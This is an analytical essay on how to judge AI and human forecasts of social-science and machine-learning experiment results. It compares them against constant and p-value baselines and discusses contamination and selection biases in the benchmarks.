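### Comparing GPT-4 with a forecast of no effect

Correlation also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. A forecaster that predicted exactly double every real effect would have a correlation of 1, but its errors would be as large as those of a forecaster that always predicted zero. In an archive where most effects are small, zero is the obvious constant forecast to compare against, and Vivalt used the same comparison for economics trials.

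Shao and colleagues tested both forecasts on the 156 comparisons with a stated hypothesis, where GPT-4's correlation was 0.81. They counted a forecast as close if the 90% confidence interval for its error lay entirely within 0.20 standard deviations of zero. Whether the constant forecast counts as close depends only on the human result. If the measured effect is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06, the far end of the interval is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.06 = 0.15, so a forecast of zero counts as close.

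| Forecast | Close to the real effect, of 156 | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 72 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 58 | 10% |
| GPT-4, rescaled | 76 | 66% |

GPT-4 made fewer close forecasts than predicting zero every time would have. Its predictions correlated highly with the results, but its squared error was only a tenth lower than the constant forecaster's. Rescaling the predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments made the error two thirds lower, so the main problem was that GPT-4 exaggerated the size of the effects.

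The 84 comparisons where a forecast of zero was not close give better evidence of skill. GPT-4's unscaled forecasts were close on 16 of them. Shao and colleagues calculated that a simulation with the same amount of random noise but no response to the treatments would be close on 1.58 on average. This analysis was exploratory, but the gap is too large to explain by chance.

GPT-4 looks weaker at predicting whether a result will be significant. Always predicting no significance would be right on 93 of the 156 comparisons. GPT-4's simulated results agreed with the human ones on 91 or 110, depending on how Shao and colleagues estimated the noise in the simulations. A significant difference between simulated groups isn't quite a forecast that a human study will find one, because significance also depends on the study's sample size. A fairer test would use the rescaled effect and the planned sample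 size to calculate a probability of significance, then compare the Brier score of those probabilities with that of a constant 40% forecast.

Rescaling works only if the factor is estimated from past results that include the nulls. Published effects tend to be inflated, so a factor estimated from published papers would usually shrink the predictions too little.

### Field experiments from economics journals

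*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested similar abilities on published papers. Field experiments test a treatment in an everyday setting, for example by offering training to job seekers. The researchers searched leading economics journals from 2000 to 2024 and kept 276 papers. The language model Claude 3 Opus then extracted each paper's design and main conclusions. The researchers removed 377 conclusions that made no sense or didn't appear in the papers, which left 1,261.

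For each conclusion, Claude wrote two false alternatives. If the paper found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that they increase it and that there is no relationship. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read the study design and chose among the three statements in shuffled order. It was right 78% of the time when it listed the factors that mattered before choosing, compared with 33% for random guessing.

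Chen, Hu and Lu do not report how many of the true conclusions were null, or how many went in the direction the original researchers had hoped for, so the score of a forecaster that relies on those base rates is unknown. Their question design suggests that nulls were rare. If a paper had found that vouchers made no difference, the "no relationship" option would have repeated the true conclusion, leaving two correct answers, but Chen, Hu and Lu checked the alternatives by hand and found no problems.

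A forecaster that always rejected "no relationship" and guessed between the other two answers would score close to 50% if there were few nulls. It could do better by working out what the researchers hoped to find. Suppose 10% of the conclusions were null and 87% of the rest went in the direction the researchers hoped for. Always choosing that direction would score 0.9 × 87% = 78%, the same as GPT-4o. These shares are invented but plausible for published papers.

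GPT-4o's errors were also consistent. The researchers asked each question 20 times, and GPT-4o was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. A model that always predicted the result each study's researchers hoped for would produce this pattern, and the 18% would be the conclusions that differed from those hopes. So would a model that had learned consistent but sometimes wrong generalizations about how people behave. Chen, Hu and Lu attribute many of the failures to difficult social topics such as ethnicity and ethical dilemmas. But in their regression for the best-performing version of GPT-4o, topic and tone together explained only 1.7% of the variation in accuracy, no more than chance could produce.

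Accuracy was highest on papers from 2024, after the model's training data ended. The researchers take this to suggest that the model wasn't recalling answers, although economists often circulate drafts years before publication. A forecaster that expects positive results still has an advantage on newer papers, but loses it when more null results are included. In the 156 survey comparisons, 60% of the results were not significant, so a forecaster that never chose "no relationship" could be right at most 40% of the time.

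## Replications, whose results are reported either way

A replication repeats a published study with new data to see whether the result appears again. In a large replication project, researchers choose the studies before anyone knows how the replications will turn out, and they report every replication they finish. About half usually fail, so a forecaster that always predicts success does little better than chance.

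When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, 36% of the replications succeeded. The largest recent set of replications comes from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to find faster ways of judging research. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. In the new data, 55% of the claims held up, or 49% if each paper counts once. The team also listed every outcome in a sample of 200 papers and found that 90% were statistically significant. Always predicting success would therefore be right for 90% of the published outcomes and 55% of the retested claims. Chauhan calls this kind of difference a null result gap.

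SCORE drew its papers at random, but some selection remains because whether anyone could repeat a study depended on cost, data and finding a researcher with the right skills. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the finished ones. Most of this selection happened before there were any results, so unwelcome results could have gone unreported only for the 34 papers that teams started but didn't finish.

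The base rate also depends on what counts as success. Projects usually require a significant effect in the original direction for a replication to count as successful. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 definitions, under which between 29% and 75% of papers replicated. A forecaster that always predicted failure would be right 71% of the time under the strictest definition, while one that always predicted success would be right 75% of the time under the most lenient.

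### How well researchers predict replications

Several replication projects asked other researchers to forecast the results, first in a survey and then in a prediction market. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the final price serves as the group's probability that it will. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, starting with the psychology markets that Dreber and colleagues reported in 2015. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) added a fifth. The table counts a forecast of 50% or more as a prediction that the finding will replicate.

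| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market forecast | Markets right | Surveys right | Better constant forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber) | 40 | 37.5% | 56% | 70% | 58% | 62.5% (always no) |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% (always yes) |
| Many Labs 2, psychology | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% | 54% (always no) |
| Papers in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% | 62% (always yes) |
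| All four | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% | 51% (always no) |
| Classic psychology, 2026 | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 64% | 57% (always yes) |

In Dreber's project, the survey did worse than always predicting failure, and the market was right on only three more findings than that strategy. In the economics project, both did only as well as always predicting success. The pooled results are stronger evidence of skill, because the markets were right on 75 findings, while predicting the same outcome for every finding would have been right on at most 53. A forecaster that knew in advance which outcome was more common in each project could have been right on 62 by always predicting it.

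Researchers overestimated how many findings would replicate. Across the four pooled projects, the average market price was about 14 percentage points above the success rate, and the average survey answer was about 12 points above it. The markets predicted success for 72 findings, of which 47 replicated. They were much more reliable when they predicted failure, getting 28 of 31 right. Their balanced accuracy was 73%, so despite the optimism they could still tell many of the findings that failed from those that replicated.

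SCORE collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers, using a prediction market and small groups that discussed each claim. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and colleagues, checks the forecasts against 37 replications. The market was right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%, each with a margin of error of about 15 points. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, for the best-performing version of each method. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were right about three quarters of the time on 132 replications.

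### Machine forecasts

SCORE also funded three AI systems, which did much worse than the people. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems roughly reproduced the spread of the experts' judgements but could not separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The developers had designed the systems to predict those judgements, and a system that learns what experts expect can also learn to expect too many successes.

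A later competition is a better test of automated methods. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated much of SCORE, gave teams hundreds of past replication outcomes for training and asked them to estimate the probability that each claim in a new set would replicate. Teams could use language models, agents or any other automated method (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). Their models' knowledge cutoffs matter little in the first round, because nobody had yet published the outcomes. Forecasts for the second round were due in January 2026, before SCORE published its replication results in April.

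| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat a constant 50% forecast | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between each team's top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The organisers scored teams by Brier score, and in the first round every team would have done better by submitting 50% for every claim. This comparison favours the teams, because each could enter up to three sets of forecasts and the organisers used their best.

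*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second, and median AUROC from 0.53 to 0.66. Always predicting success would have been right 52% of the time in the first round and 55% in the second. Teams in the second round could train on the first round's outcomes, which came from the same programme, SCORE, as the new claims. Some of the gain may reflect patterns particular to that programme. Results were worse in the third round, which took its claims from a separate project on health behaviour, but 41 claims are too few to establish why.

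The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams anchored on the earlier, higher success rates. Anchoring alone would have worsened scores very little, since a forecaster that gave every claim in the third round a 55% chance would have scored about 0.257, less than 0.01 worse than the constant 50% forecast. Overconfidence probably hurt scores more, because the claims that teams rated most likely to replicate replicated far less often than predicted.

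Some machine forecasters predict that every claim will replicate. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tested markets in which people and AI traders trade together. According to a review on PREreview, final prices in a version with only AI traders ran from about 0.62 to 0.76, and the market predicted that all 30 test claims would replicate. Its accuracy therefore equalled the share of those claims that did replicate.

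Simulating participants can instead bias predictions toward failure. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o, answer the questions from 14 studies in Many Labs 2. They counted a study as predicted to replicate if the simulated answers showed the original effect. Models sometimes gave nearly the same answer every time, which made an effect impossible to calculate, and they counted those cases as predicted failures. Most settings therefore missed at least half of the successful replications.

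The best result Saynova and colleagues highlight is an F1 score of 0.77, from the small open model Mistral 7B. Mistral produced usable answers for 11 studies, seven of which had replicated, so always predicting success would have scored 0.78. But F1 ignores correctly predicted failures, and the reported figures imply that Mistral was right on eight of the 11 studies, one more than always predicting success would have got right. GPT-4o at its best setting was right on six of ten, one fewer than always predicting success. These samples are tiny. The Many Labs 2 results also came out in 2018, so they may have been in the models' training data.

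A model can also predict a replication's measurements well without predicting whether the original finding will hold up. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to forecast 24 effects from a then-unpublished study of how people react to anger at work. The study revisited an earlier finding that anger makes men seem more competent but counts against women. GPT-4's average forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 researchers. But the researchers expected a gender bias that did not reliably appear. Their correlation was still high because most of the variation was between the six traits participants rated, such as warmth and dominance, rather than between men and women.

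### Predicting replication from the p-value

A forecaster can do well on replications by using the original study's p-value, without understanding the claim. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Gordon and colleagues split their 103 findings at an original p-value of 0.005, which other researchers had already proposed as a stricter threshold for significance. About 74% of the findings at or below this threshold replicated, compared with 28% of those above it.

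These rates imply that about 46 findings were at or below the cut-off and 57 were above it. A rule that predicts success at or below the cut-off and failure above it would be right on about 75 findings (34 + 41), as many as the prediction markets got right. The rule uses only one number from each paper, whereas the markets required dozens of people to trade for up to two weeks.

The original study's p-value is informative partly because journals prefer significant results. A finding that barely reached significance is more likely to have done so by luck. Even if the true effect is exactly as large as the original study measured, a replication with the same sample size has a 50% chance of reaching significance if the original p-value was 0.05 and an 80% chance if it was 0.005.

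Other simple facts about a study also help predict whether it will replicate. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (*Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, 2019) built a model that relies on features such as the original sample size, the effect size, and whether the claim was about one variable or an interaction between two. On replications it had not seen, the model was right 71% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.66 for the median team in the second round of the competition, although the two tests used different claims. Twardy (2021), who led SCORE's prediction markets, wrote that a simple p-value model does nearly as well as earlier markets.

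A study's field is a less dependable clue to whether it will replicate. Findings replicated much more often in the economics project than among Dreber's psychology findings, but in SCORE the rates for six disciplines ranged only from 43% to 63%, and chance could account for the differences.

Relying on p-values is a less serious flaw than base rate leakage. The p-value rule has a balanced accuracy of about 73% on the pooled findings, compared with 50% for a forecaster that always gives the same answer, because p-values help separate stronger claims from weaker ones. A government department could use the rule when deciding which published study to base a policy on. But the same score is not evidence that a model understands psychology or economics.

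Chandrashekar and colleagues argue that machine-learning models should at least match the original p-value, since they can use it as an input. A fair test would therefore compare a language model with a regression on the few facts that are easy to extract:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b₁·log(p-value) + b₂·log(sample size) + b₃·(effect size) + b₄·(interaction) + a term for the field.

q is the probability of replication, and "interaction" is 1 if the claim is about an interaction and 0 otherwise. Researchers would estimate the coefficients from older replication projects, then score the regression and the language model on the same new claims.

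The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a Brier score below 0.20 as the threshold for useful automated forecasts. On the findings that Gordon and colleagues pooled, a rule that gives each claim either a 74% or a 28% chance of replicating, depending on its p-value, scores about 0.197. That score is slightly optimistic because the two percentages come from the same findings. A language model that scored 0.19 on that set would have a skill score of 24% relative to a constant 50% forecast, but only 4% relative to the p-value rule.

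Researchers could also withhold each claim's original p-value and effect size, which the competition's organisers gave teams when available. If a model could still predict replication results from only the hypothesis and the design, it would have to be judging the claim itself, provided it hadn't seen the outcome.

### Why replications can't stand in for new ideas

Every claim in these projects was first published as a positive result. In the earlier example of 1,000 experiments, a replication project would draw its questions only from the 240 published successes, leaving out the 700 experiments that failed. It would test whether a forecaster can tell solid successes from lucky ones, but not whether the forecaster would have predicted the 700 failures.

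The p-value, the most useful clue, is also missing when a laboratory is choosing which experiments to run, because nobody has carried them out yet. A model that scores 73% on replications by reading p-values could not use that method there. The replicated claims may also be unusually well known. Half of the 28 studies that Chandrashekar and colleagues used had more than about 1,000 citations, so a model may have read years of debate about them.

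Even a perfect judge of which effects are real would get some replications wrong. The psychology and economics projects in the pooled data had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so about one in ten real effects of that size would fail to replicate. Original studies usually overestimate effects, which makes these failures more common. In SCORE, the median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

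## Forecasts of registered economics trials

Researchers who register a trial describe a treatment before anyone knows whether it works, so a registry can supply questions about new ideas, which replication projects lack. In November 2026, Vivalt used registered economics trials to test six language models on results that became public after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Most of the trials came from the American Economic Association's registry, which held more than 7,400 entries by 2023, according to Community Jameel's *Celebrating a decade of the AEA RCT registry* (2024). A few came from the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers post their plans.

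### From a plan to a forecast

A model reads a trial's registration, and the longer analysis plan if there is one, then predicts the size of each effect. In one question, from a pricing experiment, the model had to predict by how many percentage points the new conditions would change a shop visitor's chance of buying something.

Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions and GPT-6 Astra checked them. Neither model had the finished papers, so the wording could not give away the results, unlike in some of the news-based questions that Paleka and colleagues examined. Separately, Vivalt extracted the reported effects from each paper, matched them to the questions, and converted effects and forecasts to standard deviations. For example, if 30% of the control group buys something, the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.46, so a rise of 5 percentage points is 0.11 standard deviations.

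The models forecast without web search or any other tool. To screen for contamination, Vivalt accepted only papers released after a model's cutoff and searched for earlier disclosures of their findings in seminar abstracts, slides, CVs, companion papers and news coverage. Vivalt excluded a whole paper if even one of its results had been disclosed. The models also had to flag any result they recalled while forecasting. They flagged none in the 39 remaining papers but flagged some in papers excluded for earlier disclosures, so this check can catch at least some leaks.

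The models have different cutoffs, so each can be tested on a different set of papers. Only the smallest set, with 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, came out after every model's cutoff. The table gives each model's mean squared error on that set, with every paper weighted equally. Each skill score is the proportion by which the model's error is lower than a simple forecast's.

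| Forecaster | Cutoff | Squared error | Skill relative to zero | Skill relative to other papers' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Sept 2024 | 0.0299 | 25% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Aug 2025 | 0.0226 | 44% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | Dec 2025 | 0.0233 | 42% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jan 2026 | 0.0226 | 44% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jan 2026 | 0.0235 | 41% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apr 2026 | 0.0213 | 47% | 39% |
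| Other papers' mean | – | 0.0348 | 13% | 0% |
| Always zero | – | 0.0400 | 0% | −15% |

Memorized results probably explain little of the models' accuracy. Opus 4.6's training data ended five months before Opus 4.8's, yet the two models had the same error. Vivalt also removed the papers each model forecast best, one at a time, because any leaked results would probably be among them. After about half the papers were removed, every model still forecast more accurately than a baseline that used the mean of the other papers.

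### What knowing the average effect is worth

For effect sizes, the closest equivalent to a base rate is the average effect, m. The expected squared errors of two constant forecasts are

always predicting zero: m² + the variance of the effects

always predicting m: the variance of the effects.

A forecaster that always predicts the average effect, m, therefore has a mean squared error m² lower than one that always predicts zero. On the May papers the gap is 0.0400 − 0.0348 = 0.0052, which corresponds to an average effect of roughly 0.07 standard deviations. Predicting the mean of the other papers for each paper earns a skill score of 13% relative to predicting zero, without distinguishing between treatments.

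Some of Astra's 47% could come from the same source, but its 39% could not, because that score compares Astra with a forecast that already includes the average effect. The 39% is therefore the direct test for base rate leakage. It is also a demanding test, because Vivalt calculated the average from results that no forecaster could have had in advance.

The other papers' mean could still be too weak a reference if an improvement is a positive number on some questions and a negative number on others. For example, a treatment that reduces debt and raises savings improves both, but the two effects cancel out in the average. When Vivalt recoded the outcomes so that a positive number always meant an improvement, the error of the other papers' mean stayed at about 0.035, so always predicting an average-sized improvement would have done no better.

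A more detailed base rate might explain part of the 39%. A model that predicted the usual effect for each kind of outcome would beat the overall mean, as in Hamill and Juras's example of the two islands. Vivalt came closest to testing this, using older data on 47 combinations of treatment and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. Vivalt forecast each study's result from a pooled average of the other studies of the same combination. With the older effects rescaled to match the size of those in the May papers, these forecasts had a squared error of 0.0352. Astra's error on the May papers was 40% lower, but the studies were different and the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

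Comparing each forecast with the average effect in the same paper would be a stricter test. A model could beat the overall mean by identifying which trials have large effects, without being able to predict which of a trial's outcomes will change most.

### Errors, intervals and a few influential papers

Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for the other papers' mean. For an outcome that half the control group experiences, 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points. The average errors were closer, at 0.098 and 0.122, because a few large misses affect an average more than a median.

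No forecaster can predict the sampling noise in a trial's measured effect, so some error is unavoidable. For the 538 May questions with a usable standard error, Vivalt subtracted the expected noise. This reduced Astra's squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145, and the squared error from using the other papers' mean as the forecast from 0.0414 to 0.0323. Astra's skill score relative to that mean rose from 43% to 55%, and the adjusted score is a better estimate of how well Astra predicts the true effects.

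The newer models' forecasts are also less exaggerated than GPT-4's, which had a calibration slope of 0.56 on the survey experiments. On the May papers, the slope was 0.86 for Astra and Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Fable 5, so their forecasts need only slight shrinking.

Each model also gave a range that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 75–83% of the time for five of the six models and 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. Good coverage, like good calibration, doesn't require skill. The models' errors tended to be larger when their ranges were wider, which is better evidence of skill because it means the ranges partly reflected how hard each result was to predict. This may be partly because the models gave wider ranges for small trials, which have noisier results.

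The number of papers limits the precision of all these scores more than the number of questions does. GPT-5.5's skill score relative to the other papers' mean is 30% on the 32 papers released since February and 57% on the 36 released since January. The four extra papers reported large effects, typically around 0.6 standard deviations, and GPT-5.5 predicted them with a squared error of only about 0.03. Memory is again unlikely to explain the low error, because GPT-5.1 did nearly as well on those four papers and its training data ended more than a year before they appeared. But GPT-5.5's skill score nearly doubles when the four papers are added, so it is only a rough estimate. The May set looks steadier, since Astra's error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper is left out.

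Two papers supply 594 of the 862 May questions. One is about newspaper subscriptions in Brazil, and the other tests whether nursing homes respond differently to applicants of different races. The main result weights papers equally so that these two don't dominate it. Weighting questions equally instead gives Astra a skill score of about 36% relative to either simple forecast.

Both plans also included findings from a small pilot study. The nursing home plan reported racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes, so a model could have repeated those figures. Vivalt then dropped every paper whose plan included pilot findings. This left only 251 questions from 18 papers, but Astra's skill scores barely changed. A plan can also reveal the expected effect in other ways, such as in the sample size calculation. Scoring a forecaster that always predicts the effect assumed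 in that calculation would show how much the models add to the researchers' own expectations.

### Questions lost between plan and paper

The questions came from plans written mostly before the results, but only questions that a paper later answered could count towards the score. The table covers all papers released since January.

| Stage | Questions left | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the plans of 39 papers | 14,103 | 100% |
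| Matched to a reported result | 5,307 | 38% |
| Converted to standard deviations | 3,171 | 22% |
| Without quantities that are not treatment effects | 3,068 | 22% |
| Without poor matches | 1,519 | 11% |
| Without interactions with continuous variables (main sample, 36 papers) | 1,459 | 10% |

More questions are dropped for lack of a matching result than for any other reason. Many of these concern subgroups or later follow-ups, which authors may leave out for lack of space. But if authors tend to leave out outcomes that did not change, a model that expects every treatment to help would score better than it should.

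Missing results are also common for the hypotheses that researchers themselves registered. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found results for only 52% of hypotheses in trials that had produced a paper. In earlier results from the same project, *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines, and Publication Patterns in Economics* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) reports that for about 31% of the missing hypotheses, the trial's paper covered the treatment and the outcome but not the planned comparison.

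The conversion to standard deviations may leave the sample with too many yes-or-no outcomes. Converting these requires only the share of yes answers in the control group, while converting an outcome such as income requires a measure of spread that the paper may not report. This could raise the score if yes-or-no outcomes are easier to predict, but it is unclear whether they are.

Removing poor matches probably raises the score, mostly for a good reason. If researchers planned to report test scores after one year but reported them after two, a wrong forecast doesn't show poor judgement. The reviewers who made these decisions couldn't see the forecasts, so they couldn't favour a model. However, researchers sometimes change an analysis because the original one failed, and removing those questions also removes some disappointing results.

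Vivalt also favoured registrations with detailed descriptions, and found that the models tended to do better on trials with longer descriptions. The score may therefore be too high for a trial that its researchers describe in only a paragraph. It may be even less relevant to unregistered trials. Abrams, Libgober and List found in *Research Registries* that more than 90% of randomised trials in economics were unregistered, and that only half of the registered ones had been registered before the intervention began.

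Late plans can contain hints about the outcome. The plan for a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, was dated 13 May 2026 and included figures on how much students had used the tutor, which Vivalt removed before giving the text to any model. In a study of school phone bans, the researchers had already obtained and cleaned the outcome data, though they stated that they had fixed the design before looking at the effects. Researchers who have seen some of their data might drop an outcome that looks unpromising, and a forecaster would then benefit from that selection even if it were given no numbers.

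Vivalt reduced the selection by taking results from their first public release, usually a working paper. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found that 67% of the registered results in working papers were null, compared with 51% in the five most prestigious economics journals. A benchmark drawn from those five journals would have had a higher share of positive results.

### Trials that never become papers

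Because Vivalt selected trials by finding their papers, the sample excludes trials that never produced one. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found a paper for 256 of 317 registered trials after eight or nine years, so even after that long, a sample chosen this way would miss about one trial in five.

Suppose that the May papers represent four fifths of trials, and that the treatments in the other fifth did nothing. If sampling noise alone gives a squared error of 0.010 in those trials, a model that always predicts an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations there would have a squared error of 0.010 + 0.1² = 0.020. Across all the trials, the model's error would be 0.021, compared with 0.034 for always predicting zero. Its skill score would fall from 47% to 38% relative to predicting zero, and from 39% to about 31% relative to predicting the average effect. The score could also rise if weak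 trials have recognisably weak plans, because a model might correctly predict that they would fail, and it currently gets no credit for this.

The missing results may not be overwhelmingly null. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues recovered some of them from researchers, and these were null about as often as the public results. But the recovered results came from only 27 trials, whose researchers were willing to help, and the team had previously overlooked more than half of the newly available results in existing documents.

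Many of the other missing results don't exist. Authors explained the absence of results for 653 hypotheses from 48 trials. For 18% of the hypotheses, the intervention had failed or never taken place, and for another 31% it had taken place but produced no data. For about 40%, the researchers had data but either had not finished analyzing it or thought the sample was too small. Benchmark builders who followed every trial to its end could collect many of these results.

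A benchmark could also have AI systems estimate how likely a trial is to produce a result at all. A government choosing between two programmes would want to know if one will probably collapse before anyone can measure its effect, and a forecast of effect size doesn't include that information.

Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues needed about 11 hours per trial to record the hypotheses and search for results. Sending authors a partly completed report on their own trial raised the share of hypotheses with an available result by about 6 percentage points, but also offering money or a research assistant made no difference. Benchmark builders can store forecasts when researchers register their trials and score the forecasts as results arrive, so they don't have to wait eight years to test a current model.

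### How people do on similar questions

Researchers already collect human forecasts in this way on the Social Science Prediction Platform. A team posts a description of its study and a survey that usually takes 5 to 20 minutes, and forecasters predict the results. In one survey, they predicted whether telling people to decide with the "head" or the "heart" would change how many chose a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $15. Surveys typically receive about 50 responses, some of them from a panel of paid forecasters.

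In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the first 100 projects on the platform they lead. The projects received 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were more accurate than other people, although expertise in a study's field didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate, which Vivalt (2025) attributes to particular people being overconfident.

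Overestimating an effect can leave an experiment too small to detect it. The sample size a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. For the usual 80% chance of detection, a trial needs about 390 people per group if the effect is 0.2 standard deviations and about 1,570 if it is 0.1. A team that relied on a forecast twice the true size would therefore recruit a quarter of the people it needed. For this reason, DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with a good record.

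Experts can look much worse when their forecasts are compared with a forecast of no effect. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared predictions from 640 professional behavioural scientists, across five studies, with simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". The scientists were consistently no better than the rules and often worse. This is compatible with the platform's results, because exaggerated forecasts can rank effects correctly and still have larger errors than a forecast of zero. Averaging many forecasts also cancels some of the noise in individual ones.

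In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Gulzar describes an experiment in which students, academics and policy practitioners forecast the results of a field trial. They were too optimistic about the treatment, and telling some of them that a pilot had found null results made no difference.

People do not always overestimate success. Forecasters underestimated how much economists report. They expected 76% of the hypotheses in the economics registry to have no available result, but Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found that 58% had none at that stage of the project.

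None of this shows that models forecast trials better than people do. Vivalt didn't collect human forecasts for the same papers, and the models read full plans while people on the platform usually read a short summary. A fair comparison would give models and people the same material and score them on the same trials. Some suitable trials may already be on the platform, because the *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to post there after it accepts their Registered Reports and before they have outcome data. Null results from those trials would be much less likely to go unpublished.

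## Machine-learning experiments run in order to be predicted

Benchmark builders can avoid relying on published research by running their own experiments, keeping all the results and asking models to predict them. Machine learning suits this design because an experiment can be a program that runs in minutes and outputs a score. Unreleased results also can't be in a model's training data.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) used this design on eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The tasks include identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. For each task, the researchers started from a program that scored near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. A language model proposed four changes to it, then two more changes to each of the four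 resulting programs. The same model implemented each change, and the researchers measured the new score. In one case, adding a second model and averaging the two sets of predictions cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361.

Three models each proposed 12 ideas per task, or 288 in all. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 because the run failed or a forecaster gave no usable prediction, which left 269. To balance the outcomes, they asked the models for ideas that would improve the score in half the cases and worsen it in the other half. The ideas meant to worsen the score had to look plausible and could not involve sabotage or hint at the expected direction.

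Five models then predicted the new scores from the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the code changes. Because the tasks use different measures, the researchers divided each score change by σ, the standard deviation of the score changes on that task.

| Forecaster | Variance explained (R²) | Slope | Right direction | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
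| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

The last column is inferred from R². If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks highest beats the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does, on average. The best of ten ideas would be about 1.54σ above average, and the one Opus 5.5 ranks highest would be about 1.08σ above. The bell curve is only a rough fit, because most of the ideas changed the score very little and a few changed it by more than 3σ.

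Every slope is below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. But their slope is the rise in the prediction per unit of actual change, which is the reverse of the calibration slopes for the survey experiments and economics trials. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would also have a slope below 1 in this direction, because its predictions should vary less than the outcomes. The two slopes multiply to give R², so dividing R² by the reported slope gives the usual calibration slope, which is 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and 0.13/0.21 = 0.62 for Kimi K3. By that measure, both models' predictions are somewhat exaggerated.

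### Guessing the request

Asking for bad ideas creates a new possible leak. A forecaster that could tell which request an idea came from could predict whether the score would rise or fall without judging the idea. Bansal and colleagues report how often each model's ideas moved the score as requested.

| Model that proposed the ideas | Improved when asked to improve | Did not improve when asked to worsen | Moved as requested |
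|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 85% | 74% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 73% | 63% |
| All | 67% | 81% | 74% |

A forecaster that always guessed the request correctly would be right about the direction 74% of the time, beating GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and coming within 2 points of GPT-6 Astra. One that always predicted a worse score would be right 57% of the time. These rates count failed runs, which the main analysis leaves out. Depending on how the 19 dropped ideas turned out, the first forecaster's accuracy on the other 269 could be anywhere from 72% to 79%.

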